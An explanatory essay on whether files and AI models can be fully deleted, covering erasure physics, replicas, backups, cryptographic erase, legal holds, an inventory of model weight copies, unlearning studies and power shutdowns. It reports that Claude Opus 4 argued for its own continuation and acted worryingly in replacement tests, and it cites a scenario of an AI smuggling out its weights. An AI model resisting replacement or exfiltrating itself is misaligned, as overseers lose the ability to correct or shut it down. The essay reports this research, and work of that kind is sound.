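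The no-deleting theorem has a more alarming name and even less to do with files. Pati and Braunstein, in *Impossibility of deleting an unknown quantum state* (2000), considered a machine that receives two photons in the same unknown state of polarization, the direction in which light vibrates. The machine is supposed to blank one photon and leave the other as it was. It could do this for two horizontal photons or for two vertical ones. But a photon can also be in a blend of the two, α*H* + β*V*, where α and β are unknown numbers. The state of the pair is then

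α²*HH* + β²*VV* + αβ(*HV* + *VH*)

and the last term contains mixed pairs, one horizontal and one vertical. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine has to act on each term separately and add up the results. Pati and Braunstein showed that the sum comes out as one intact photon and one blank only if the machine's own parts end up holding the missing state. It would have moved the information and not deleted it.

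The theorem does not forbid erasure. Pati and Braunstein say explicitly that one can swap an unknown quantum state for a blank one and dump the original into the environment. Nor does it apply to a file, whose bits are like photons that are always either horizontal or vertical, never an unknown blend. Copying shows the difference clearly, because a related theorem says that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and people copy files all the time. (That restriction on copying is also what makes it possible to certify the deletion of quantum data, a technique that doesn't carry over to ordinary model files.)

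### Burning a book

In *On burning a lump of coal*, Alonso-Serrano and Visser (2015) calculated that the light from a furnace carries away about 3.9 bits of entropy per photon on average, give or take 2.5. They remarked that the fuel could just as well be an encyclopaedia. They treated burning as an ordinary unitary process, which conserves information, so the encyclopaedia's text would survive in principle.

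Those 3.9 bits measure how much an observer who knows only the furnace's temperature doesn't know about the photon. They aren't a piece of the text that someone could read off it. *Entropy budget for Hawking evaporation* (2017) explains that if the burning preserves the information, it is in correlations between photons, which the calculation leaves out, and can't be found by examining the photons one at a time.

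A 300-gram paperback releases about 4.5 million joules when it burns. If all of that energy left as light from a furnace at 1,000 kelvin, it would make about 10²⁶ photons. The text of a 100,000-word novel takes up around 5 million bits, so there would be about 20 billion billion photons for every bit of text. In a real fire, much of the energy leaves as hot gas instead, and the record of the book is spread across molecules of smoke and air as well as light.

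To recover the novel, someone would have to capture nearly all of this and reverse the fire, controlling the photons and molecules together precisely enough to undo every collision. Each air molecule collides billions of times a second, and a tiny error in one collision soon changes the ones that follow. Light that escaped through a window into a clear sky would be 18 million kilometres away after a minute, and nothing can catch up with it. The no-hiding theorem guarantees that a suitable operation exists mathematically, but it doesn't show how to perform it.

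If a book is only charred, the ink may still be legible on the blackened pages, in which case the information never left the book. The faint magnetic traces that researchers looked for on overwritten disks are leftovers of this kind, and they are a reason to erase more thoroughly. Further burning would not remove the record in the smoke, and no reader could use it, so that record does not call for more thorough erasure.

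Erasing a model's weights from a disk transfers the information in them to the drive's waste heat, which spreads into the casing, the air and the walls of the room within hours. Landauer's minimum makes up less than a trillionth of that heat. No one, including a state with a laboratory, could recover the weights from it. Physics therefore allows people to destroy a file beyond anyone's ability to read it, and a forgotten backup is a far more serious threat to deletion than the conservation of information.

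## Deleting every copy in a data centre: replicas, backups and encryption keys

Anyone holding a drive can destroy the data on it, but the owner of a file in a large storage system usually doesn't know which drives it is on. The system is also designed to preserve the file if any one of those drives is lost, using two kinds of copy. A *replica* is a live copy that the system keeps in step with the original so that the service can continue through a failure. A *backup* is a copy of a past state, which the operator stores separately in order to restore lost data. Deleting a file should remove its replicas almost immediately but not its backups, which are kept partly so that people can undo deletions they regret.

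### Why a database records a deletion

Even replicas don't follow reliably. Cassandra is a free database program that spreads data over many machines, or *nodes*, and one page of its documentation, Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones*, shows what would happen if each node simply removed whatever a user deleted. Suppose three nodes each hold a replica of the tenant's passport scan, and the third is offline when the delete command arrives:

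| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | scan | scan | scan |
| After the deletion | empty | empty | scan |
| After node 3 returns and the database repairs itself | scan | scan | scan |

The repair is a routine process that compares the nodes and copies data to any that lack it. A missing scan looks the same whether a user deleted it or it never arrived, so the repair copies the scan back to the first two nodes. Cassandra's developers call data that return this way a *zombie*.

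To prevent this, Cassandra records a deletion by writing new data, a time-stamped marker called a *tombstone*. It then ignores any version of the scan older than the marker. When the third node returns, the repair copies the tombstone to it, so all three nodes treat the scan as deleted.

Immediately after the deletion, the database holds slightly more data than before, because it has both the scan and the tombstone that marks it as deleted. The database removes the scan later, during *compaction*, when it merges its files into new ones and leaves out deleted data. The scan and the tombstone may be in different files, and the database can't safely drop the tombstone until a single compaction includes both.

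Tombstones take up space, so by default Cassandra lets them expire after ten days, which gives a broken node time to recover and receive the deletions it missed. If a node stays disconnected for longer, the others may already have discarded both the scan and the tombstone. The returning node then holds the only version, and the Apache Cassandra project warns that the database will treat it as new data and copy it to the other nodes. An operator who knows how long the node was disconnected can wipe it before reconnecting it. A longer expiry period would also help, but the database would carry more dead data.

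### Six months at Google

Google Cloud, which rents storage and computing power to other organizations, describes its own process in a document that it last updated in May 2024. Suppose the letting agency keeps its tenants' files there and closes the project that contains them:

1. **The request.** Google aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours.
2. **A recovery period.** For up to 30 days, Google suspends the project without deleting its data, in case the agency made a mistake. It then signals every product that holds some of the project's data to begin deleting, and repeats the signal if necessary until they have all acknowledged it.
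3. **The live systems.** Most products mark the space as available and overwrite it over time. In a huge table, removing a few entries means rewriting all the entries around them, so Google saves up this work and does it at regular intervals, a process called garbage collection. The live copies have generally gone about two months after the request, which allows for two major rounds.
4. **The backups.** Google takes snapshots of its live systems every day, week and month. Once the agency's files have left the live systems, they no longer enter new snapshots, but the old snapshots keep them until they expire and newer ones overwrite them. This should happen within six months of the request.

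Google commits to finishing all four stages within about 180 days. The delay in the last stage is hard to avoid because a snapshot combines a great deal of data in one file, and an operator who edited old snapshots after every deletion would risk damaging the copies needed to recover from a disaster. Removing one person's records from such a file is just as hard when that person has a right to erasure under European data protection law.

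The commitment covers only Google's own systems. If an agency employee downloaded the files to an office computer, closing the project does not delete that copy.

Google Cloud also says that its staff track each drive by barcode from purchase to destruction, and that metal detectors and cameras help to stop anyone carrying one out. When staff retire a drive, they overwrite it with zeros and check the result, or crush or shred it if they can't erase it. Customer data on the drives is also encrypted, so a leftover fragment is much less useful to a thief. But the barcodes only track the drives, so staff can't use them to tell whether a file on one drive is a copy of a file deleted elsewhere.

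Deleted data can also come back through a backup. Suppose the agency backs up its server on Sunday, deletes the scan on Monday, and restores Sunday's backup after a crash on Wednesday. The scan returns, and nothing on the restored server shows that it should be gone, because the backup was made before the deletion was recorded. The next backup copies the scan again, and the wait for old backups to expire starts over. The agency can prevent this by keeping a separate list of deletions and repeating them after every restoration, but the list has to survive the crash, and whoever restores the server has to remember that it exists.

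### Copies that resist deletion

Some copies are designed to outlast a delete request. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that overwriting can't work on write-once media, so the owner of a write-once disc has to destroy it to get rid of the data. Other systems use software to get a similar effect on ordinary drives. An administrator sets a date for each file, and until then the software blocks everyone, including the administrator, from deleting it. Companies use these locks against ransomware, in which an attacker scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Attackers often try to delete the backups first. The lock can't make an exception for an administrator who decides to delete a file early, because an attacker may have stolen the administrator's password.

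Offline tape is also out of reach, because no command sent over the network can affect a cartridge once somebody has taken it out of the drive and put it on a shelf. To delete one file, an employee has to find the right cartridge and load it. Tape drives write data in sequence, so the employee would normally have to copy everything worth keeping to another tape and erase the first one completely. Waiting for the tape's expiry date, if it has one, is much less work.

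A *legal hold* can turn ordinary data into a copy of this kind, because it requires a company to keep possible evidence that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other news organizations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted the company to keep its logs of ChatGPT's output. Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep them all. At a hearing in January 2025, she asked whether it could instead set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or make them anonymous. OpenAI objected that many privacy laws provide for such deletions.

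By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would set the chats aside without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because of privacy laws.

OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Under the order, a deleted chat still disappeared from the user's account at once, but the company kept a copy in separate storage. The order affected the free version of ChatGPT and most paid ones. It did not affect the versions for large companies and universities, or business customers whose contracts say that OpenAI never stores their data.

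OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that the company agreed to keep preserving the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In an update that October, OpenAI described the remaining material as limited user data from April to September 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team. A company can therefore promise in good faith to delete data within 30 days and still have it months later.

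### The odds of missing a copy

Suppose a company has 500 copies of a file and a 0.1% chance of missing any particular one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 5,000 copies, it would be over 99%. To reduce the chance to 1% with 500 copies, the company would need to lower its chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 50,000.

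If the company ran the whole deletion again, it would probably miss the same copies, because it would work from the same list. If the failures were independent, with each copy again having a 0.1% chance of being missed, the second run would cut the chance that any copy survived from 39% to 0.05%.

In practice, one failure often leaves many copies undeleted. A node that was offline for a month missed every deletion in that month, and a backup system left off the list of systems to clear keeps all its tapes. Suppose the 500 copies sit in ten systems with 50 copies each, and the company has a 0.1% chance of missing each system entirely and otherwise deletes everything in it. The chance that any copy survives is then only about 1%, but a missed system leaves 50 copies instead of one.

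The 0.1% figure applies only to copies the company knows about, because it can't measure its failure rate on any others. The chance of missing an unrecorded copy is close to 100%. If there is a one-in-five chance that an engineer once made such a copy, the 39% chance in the original example that a copy survives rises to about 51%. Perfect deletion of the 500 listed copies would lower that only to 20%. The company would gain more from finding out who has been copying the file than from improving its erasure software.

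### Destroying the key instead

With encryption, an owner can make data unreadable without finding every copy. An encryption program uses a secret number, the *key*, to turn a file into *ciphertext*, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key. In a *cryptographic erase*, the owner destroys the key and leaves the ciphertext where it is. Chandramouli and Hibbard say this may be the only viable way to purge data from cloud storage, where customers have no direct access to the drives.

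Large systems commonly use two layers of keys:

1. The system picks a random *data key* and encrypts the file with it.
2. It encrypts the data key with a second key, the *master key*, and stores the encrypted data key next to the file.
3. The master key stays in a separate service, ideally inside hardware that never releases it.
4. When somebody opens the file, the system sends the encrypted data key to that service and gets the usable data key back. It decrypts the file and then discards the data key.

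The owner can make every copy of the file unreadable by destroying the master key, which isn't stored with the file. Without it, nobody can decrypt the data keys needed to read the copies. Destroying the data keys instead would still require finding every copy, because each replica and backup contains an encrypted data key.

But a master key may protect many files, and destroying it makes all of them unreadable. The system's designers therefore have to decide in advance what people will want to delete separately. If the letting agency uses one master key for all its tenants, it can't erase just one tenant's records by destroying the key.

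Cryptographic erase works even on copies nobody can locate. A tape on a shelf, a write-once disc, an old page in a flash drive's spare area and a replica on a node that comes back after a month all contain ciphertext, so destroying the key makes them unreadable without anyone touching them. Google Cloud uses the method in its main file storage service, and notes that a deletion there can take effect before the system has overwritten the data. Old backups may still contain the files for months, but nobody can read them without the key.

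A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so a 1 TB file is about 31 billion times larger than the key that protects it. If an operator keeps three copies of the key in guarded places and has a 0.1% chance of failing to destroy each, the chance that at least one survives is 0.3%, compared with 39% for 500 copies of the file at the same failure rate. The operator still has to find every copy of the key, but the key is much smaller than the file and nobody needs to pass it around.

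#### Ways it can fail

Cryptographic erase has no effect on copies that were never encrypted or that somebody has decrypted. If the agency started encrypting its files a year after it began scanning passports, the first year's scans may still be readable in old backups. People also have to decrypt a file to use it, and an employee who opens a scan and emails it to a colleague has made a copy that can be read without the key.

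The key may also have copies. An operator that lost its only master key would lose all the data encrypted with it, so a careful operator backs the key up, and must then be able to find every backup to erase the data. According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, NIST cautions in its final guidance that destroying keys to erase data may be unsuitable if anyone has backed them up, stored them externally or left them with a third party for safekeeping. BitRaser adds that the owner also has to erase any keys used to encrypt or generate other keys. Destroying a key calculated from a password, for example, achieves little while somebody remembers the password and can calculate the key again.

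The ciphertext also has to stay unreadable for as long as it exists. If a 128-bit key is truly random, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and an attacker trying a billion billion of them every second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one. A mistake in generating the key is a more realistic danger. If a faulty device chose its keys from only a billion possibilities, an attacker making a million guesses a second could try them all in 17 minutes.

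Overwriting is safer against future attacks than cryptographic erasure, because it leaves an attacker almost nothing to work on. After a cryptographic erase, someone who has kept the ciphertext can wait decades for a flaw to be found in the cipher. A passport scan would probably be worthless by then, but some secrets stay sensitive for longer.

Many drives now encrypt everything they store and don't let the user turn this off. Chandramouli and Hibbard see a benefit in having the drive manage its own key, because its controller can directly access where the key is stored. Ordinary software may not be able to, for the same reason that it can't reliably overwrite a file on a flash drive. These drives may leave some areas unencrypted, such as the area for programs that run before the computer starts up. The owner also has to trust the manufacturer to have built the encryption properly, as with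 a plain erase command.

The final version of NIST's guidance, published in September 2025, gives more attention to erasing data by destroying encryption keys than the previous edition did. Chandramouli and Hibbard widen the range of keys that an organization may destroy for this purpose, refer readers to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 for how to wipe them, and clarify when it may be acceptable to rely on keys managed outside the device. The last change is useful to cloud customers, because a customer who keeps the master key can destroy it without the provider's help. But the provider must still have handled the data key each time it opened the file, and the customer has to trust that it didn't keep a copy.

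A cryptographic erase doesn't get around a legal hold either, because a company that has to preserve its files in a usable form also has to preserve the keys.

### When nobody keeps a copy

The same arrangement makes data easier to lose by accident, since an operator that loses a master key has erased all the data that depend on it. More often, data are lost because nobody made a second copy.

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. Workers had been replacing batteries without first turning off the power to the battery rack, according to the state audit described in The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Government services took 95 days to recover fully. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs, nearly six times the data centre's own estimate.

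The fire directly damaged 96 systems, including G-Drive, where 125,000 government officials stored their working files. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* quotes an interior ministry official as saying that G-Drive, unlike other systems, had no backup because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". The ministry concluded that all 858 TB was permanently lost. That much storage could hold more than 800 copies of an AI model of the size Barnett gives for the top open models.

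Other systems besides G-Drive were vulnerable too. Only 28 of the 647 systems at the Daejeon site had a second server ready to take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to figures obtained by a legislator's office and reported in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). If there had been backups in the same room, they might well have burned too. Copies that share a building or an administrator tend to disappear together, whether by accident or by deletion.

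Even so, some G-Drive files survived the fire because somebody had needed a copy for another purpose. Officials also store documents in a separate system when they submit them for approval, so the ministry believed that final reports had survived. The worst losses seem to have been at the Ministry of Personnel Management, which reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive and none on its own computers, according to The Asia Business Daily.

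The fire is good evidence that digital data can disappear completely. In one respect it is better evidence than a deliberate deletion, after which somebody may be hiding a copy, because 125,000 people had strong reason to come forward if they had one. But G-Drive was lost because the government had not thought it worth backing up, so the case doesn't show that data which people value and have already copied will disappear in the same way.

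The government responded by planning more copies. In October 2026 it announced that its 76 most important systems would run from two data centres, and that another site would replicate 121 of the Daejeon systems in real time by the middle of 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. The extra copies will make officials much less likely to lose their files, but deleting a file will mean searching more places.

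## What would have to be deleted to remove an AI model

The South Korean officials lost their files because nobody had made a second copy. By contrast, training an AI model and serving it to customers both routinely produce copies. To remove a model completely, its developer would first have to list them all. The list would be long even in the easiest case, where nobody has published or stolen the model's weights and every copy is with the developer or a company working for it.

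### Copies from training

A large training run lasts weeks or months, and some of its hardware will fail during that time. The developer therefore saves a *checkpoint* at regular intervals, so that a crash loses only a few hours of work. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment, usually with the other data the software needs to resume training.

Those other data can take up more space than the weights. For each weight, training software typically keeps a precise version and two running averages of recent corrections to it, each taking up four bytes. The total is 12 bytes per weight, so a model that takes up 1 TB when customers use it, at one byte per weight, may take up 12 TB in each checkpoint.

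A checkpoint from the first hours of training is nearly worthless, but one from the last week may be almost as capable as the finished model. A checkpoint from in between saves whoever has it part of the training. For example, someone with the code, the training data and a checkpoint from day 60 of a 90-day run can resume there and pay for only the last 30 days.

The run also fills the memory of thousands of GPUs. Barnett points out that developers typically train frontier models using many instances of the weights on different hardware. Often, each instance processes different data, and the software combines the resulting corrections to the weights. These copies disappear when the run ends unless somebody has saved them.

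### Copies from serving and research

One instance can answer only a limited number of customers at once, so a popular model needs hundreds or thousands of instances, each with its own copy of the weights in memory. A server running an instance may keep another copy on its drive so that it can restart without fetching 1 TB over the network.

Developers also sell access through cloud companies, which may hold the weights in their own data centres and make their own copies. The developer can tell a cloud company to delete the model, but the company's staff and software have to do it, and old backups may take months to expire.

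Compressed versions, with weights rounded to save space, also count as copies. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the 1 TB model to 0.5 TB and may make its answers slightly less accurate.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples, for instance to improve a model's medical answers. If it changes all the weights, the result is another complete model that can still do most of what the original could. Engineers can save money by leaving the weights unchanged and storing a small correction. Suppose one layer has a table of weights, *W*, with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Engineers can train two thin tables, *A* with 16 columns and *B* with 16 rows, and have the layer compute *f*((*W* + *AB*)*x*). *A* and *B* together contain 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in *W*. The correction does nothing without *W*, so a developer who has erased every copy of the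 original model doesn't need to erase the correction too.

Staff also make copies of the weights. A researcher may copy them to another cluster for an experiment, or an engineer may keep an old version to compare with the next one. Outside evaluators can usually test a model by sending it questions, but those who need to examine its internal workings may need the weights.

### Counting the copies

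Suppose a developer has a 1 TB model and makes copies as follows. The numbers are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large commercial service.

| Kind of copy | Assumption | Copies | TB each | Total TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 3 replicas at each of 2 sites | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Checkpoints | One kept per day for 90 days, each stored twice | 180 | 12 | 2,160 |
| Server memory | 1,000 running instances | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
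| Server drives | One stored copy per instance | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cloud partners | 2 partners, 5 regions each, 3 replicas per region | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Compressed versions | 2 versions, 6 copies each | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 20 complete versions, 3 copies each | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Staff and evaluators | Copies on research machines | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **2,318** | | **4,292** |

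Stopping every instance removes the copies in memory, but 1,318 copies remain in storage. They total 3,292 TB, nearly four times as much data as the Daejeon fire destroyed.

The total depends heavily on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. If it saved one every hour and kept them all, the checkpoints alone would take up almost 52,000 TB. If it kept only one a day, it would discard 2,070 of the 2,160, but some of the discarded checkpoints may still be readable on the drives until new data overwrites them.

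The number of copies is a poor guide to how hard they are to delete. With 10,000 instances instead of 1,000, the total would rise to 20,318, but the developer's deployment software should have a record of every server and be able to wipe them all together. The 30 copies on research machines make up only about 1% of the total in the table, but there may be no list of them. If everyone kept the stored files encrypted, destroying the keys would make most of the copies in the table unreadable at once, but not any decrypted copies that researchers had saved.

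### Why developers keep retired models

A developer that retires a model usually has little reason to start deleting it. Cloud storage costs roughly $20 per terabyte per month, so keeping the six copies of the final weights in the example would cost $1,440 a year. Replacing them might require another $100 million training run.

Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights dates from November 4, 2025. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons for concern about retiring models:

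- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, and it took more worrying actions when the test left it no other option.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

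Anthropic still retires models, because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is much cheaper, and Anthropic describes the commitment as "a small and low-cost first step" that avoids permanently ruling out any options. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and to keep the transcript with the weights. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic restated the commitment in February 2026, after Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full process.

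Other developers seem to have promised less. In late 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. This is one observer's impression, and other labs may keep their old models without having promised to.

Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* welcomes the policy as a precedent but argues that the case that it does good directly is weaker than it first appears. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström raises a more serious objection in *On model weight preservation*. He imagines an AI with dangerous abilities in biological weapons, hacking or self-improvement, which Anthropic would need to be able to shut down quickly. He writes that Anthropic's data centres ought, "to put it vividly", to have sprinklers filled with gasoline. He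 argues that keeping the weights after such a shutdown could be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them, or the AI itself or a related model might smuggle them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that case.

The objection seems right for a sufficiently dangerous model. A company could address it by writing an exception into the policy in advance. It would have to decide who may invoke the exception, and whether investigators need the weights first to find out what went wrong.

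### What remains after the last copy

A developer that erased everything in the table would still have most of what it used to make the model. The training data are in separate files, and much of the original text may also be on public websites. The code is small, and many engineers are likely to have copies. Logs and internal reports record which settings worked and which experiments failed, and can save a second team from repeating expensive mistakes.

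The people who built a model also remember how they did it, and no one can erase that knowledge. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can currently advance the frontier meaningfully, which might make it harder for a state to recruit them in secret. He suggests that governments could interview researchers regularly about their work, but this would be less effective if the researchers moved to uncooperative countries.

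The deleted model may also have left descendants through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 92%, "Sydney" 6% and "Melbourne" 1%. An ordinary training text supplies only the word "Canberra", but the teacher's probabilities also indicate which wrong answers are nearly right. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

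−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next word and *q*ᵢ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Somebody who can see only the teacher's written answers can still train a student on them, though each answer carries less information.

Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and doesn't require the existing model's weights. Stored conversations, such as the ChatGPT logs that OpenAI had to keep for the New York Times lawsuit, could therefore be used for distillation long after a developer had deleted the model that produced them. The new model would learn only the behaviour that those conversations cover, and if it were much smaller, it would probably be less capable than the original.

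A student model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. Research summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2025 found that a model can become misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) after training on acceptable-looking reasoning written by a misaligned model. A developer that deleted a model for behaving dangerously would therefore also need to check the models trained on its outputs, even if those outputs looked harmless.

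### The falling cost of rebuilding

Somebody who has no copy and no student can train a similar model from scratch, and this gets cheaper every year. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year and the price of computing stays the same, a training run that costs *C*₀ today will cost

*C* = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

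after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *r* that range from 3 to 60. The table applies three rates to a $100 million run.

| Yearly fall in compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $463 |

The last figure, a rate of 60, may describe some kinds of progress over a short period, but it would be rash to expect it to continue for three years. Even rates of 3 and 6 lead to prices that differ eightfold after three years, so the evidence doesn't support quoting a single future price.

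The formula also covers only the final training run. A new team has to pay for staff, data and failed attempts, and it needs access to suitable hardware. But chips may get cheaper, and the team knows from the start that such a model is possible.

Deleting a model therefore only delays when others can train an equivalent one. A group with $1 million could afford to train the $100 million model after about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold each year, or 2.6 years if it falls sixfold. Governments could try to slow this fall by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks they would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

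### Exact copies and equivalent models

A rebuilt model would almost certainly not have the same weights as the original. Training usually starts from random numbers, and the result depends on the order of the data and on tiny rounding differences between machines. A developer that had recorded the starting numbers and data order and carefully controlled the software might reproduce the weights exactly, but an outsider could not.

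Whether an equivalent model matters as much as an exact copy depends on why someone wanted the original gone. If they wanted it gone because it could help people make biological weapons, an equivalent model is just as bad, so deleting the original gives lasting protection only if nobody builds another.

Deletion can achieve more when the problem is in the weights themselves, for example because a company trained the model on stolen photographs or an attacker planted a hidden instruction in it. A model trained independently on other data would not normally share the defect, although one trained on the faulty model's outputs might.

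An investigator who wants to know why a model caused an accident needs that model's exact weights. The same is probably true for users attached to a particular model, and for anyone worried about that model's welfare.

### Removing knowledge while keeping the model

A developer might prefer to remove only the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest of the model. Researchers call this *unlearning*. Strictly defined, unlearning should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that exact unlearning is computationally infeasible for large language models. An approach called SISA does offer exact guarantees, but it divides the training data into parts and keeps intermediate checkpoints, so a developer that used it would have more files to find if it later wanted to delete the whole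 model.

The finished model may not contain enough information to work out what a model retrained without the deleted data would look like. For example, a very simple "model" might store only the largest number in its training data. The datasets {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9} would both produce 9. If somebody asks the developer to remove the 9, the retrained model would store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the developer can't tell from the stored 9 which case applies. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that several standard learning methods face limits of this kind when the developer has only the model and the examples to remove.

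Most practical methods only adjust the weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) objects to calling this unlearning, because suppressing an answer doesn't make the model resemble one that never saw the data.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested public models that other researchers had treated to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). When the models had to choose a letter, their accuracy fell towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct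 answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

This count alone doesn't prove that the knowledge survived, because a model that had never seen the cybersecurity texts might also get some answers right from general knowledge. The experiments on individual neurons are stronger evidence. Each neuron in these models multiplies a fixed list of numbers by how strongly it fires, then adds the result to a running total. After some treatments, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text, which added enough noise to disrupt the answer. With other methods, the model still seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers, then suppress it near the end.

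The Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), reports that a tested model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, resetting a few dozen neurons was enough to return some suppressed answers to first place. For two methods, the researchers removed a single shared direction from the model's internal signals, and the correct answer then came first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. The intervention added no facts about cybersecurity, so these answers must still have been recoverable from the weights.

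The study didn't test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack and, as Inc. Russia notes, it doesn't prove that complete removal is impossible. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some other tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model, so a fact that seems to have been recovered may have come from the test.

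Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had largely avoided this problem in 2024. As 新智元 describes their experiment, they retrained models on some of the facts that had been removed from them, then asked about other removed facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. Recovery may not require changing the weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models that seemed to have forgotten something could still reveal it when researchers reworded their questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

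Keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the beginning may work better. Anthropic tested a method called GRAM, which directs each sensitive subject to its own module during training. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the subject, without making the model worse overall. Retraining on a small amount of harmful data did little to bring the ability back. The largest model in the test had 5 billion weights, 1/200 as many as the model in the inventory. Even perfect removal may not be enough. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model may reconstruct a dangerous ability by combining harmless facts it still has.

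GRAM also cannot be used on models that already exist. A developer could instead distil a treated model into a new network that starts from random weights. The new network learns from the treated model's outputs but does not copy its weights, where the suppressed knowledge remains. Early experiments suggest that this makes the knowledge much harder to restore. The developer would still have to delete all the checkpoints and copies of the original model.

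## What switching off the hardware does to a model

Erasing every stored copy of a model could take its developer months, because old backups expire slowly. Cutting the power to the computers that run it takes minutes, so in an emergency people would probably try that first. The case that this doesn't get rid of the model is a short argument:

1. A model is stored information, mainly a file of weights.
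2. Running the model takes power, but keeping the file does not.
3. Cutting the power therefore ends the running instances and leaves the files intact.
4. Someone, or some piece of software, can load the files again.
5. So switching off the hardware does not remove the model.

The first three steps are matters of fact, with one small exception. If the power fails in the first hour of a training run, before the software has saved a checkpoint, the weights are lost because they exist only in memory. This can't happen to a finished model unless somebody has already erased its files.

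The fourth step is plainly true if the owner of a data centre wants the service back, but for practical purposes it is false if every remaining copy is encrypted and nobody has the key.

Whether the conclusion needs the fourth step depends on what "remove" means. If it means that no copy exists, the first three steps are enough to show that a shutdown doesn't remove the model. The fourth is needed if "remove" means that nobody can use the model again. Someone who says "just unplug it" may mean only this, and may accept that the file survives.

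### A power cut at a data centre

Large data centres have batteries and generators, so disconnecting one from the grid does not stop its computers at once. Suppose a data centre is serving one model to customers and training another when its operator cuts off both the grid and the backup power.

Switching off the hardware clears its working memory, apart from traces that soon fade. This erases each instance's copy of the weights, but the same weights remain in storage. It also erases the instance's working state, including the conversation so far. If the software saved the conversation's text, which takes up less than a megabyte even at 100,000 words, a new instance can recompute the rest of the working state from it. If the text was only in memory, it is permanently lost.

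An agent loses any progress it hadn't saved if its hardware is switched off in the middle of a task. But the shutdown doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. Emails it sent aren't recalled, and a program it started on another company's server keeps running.

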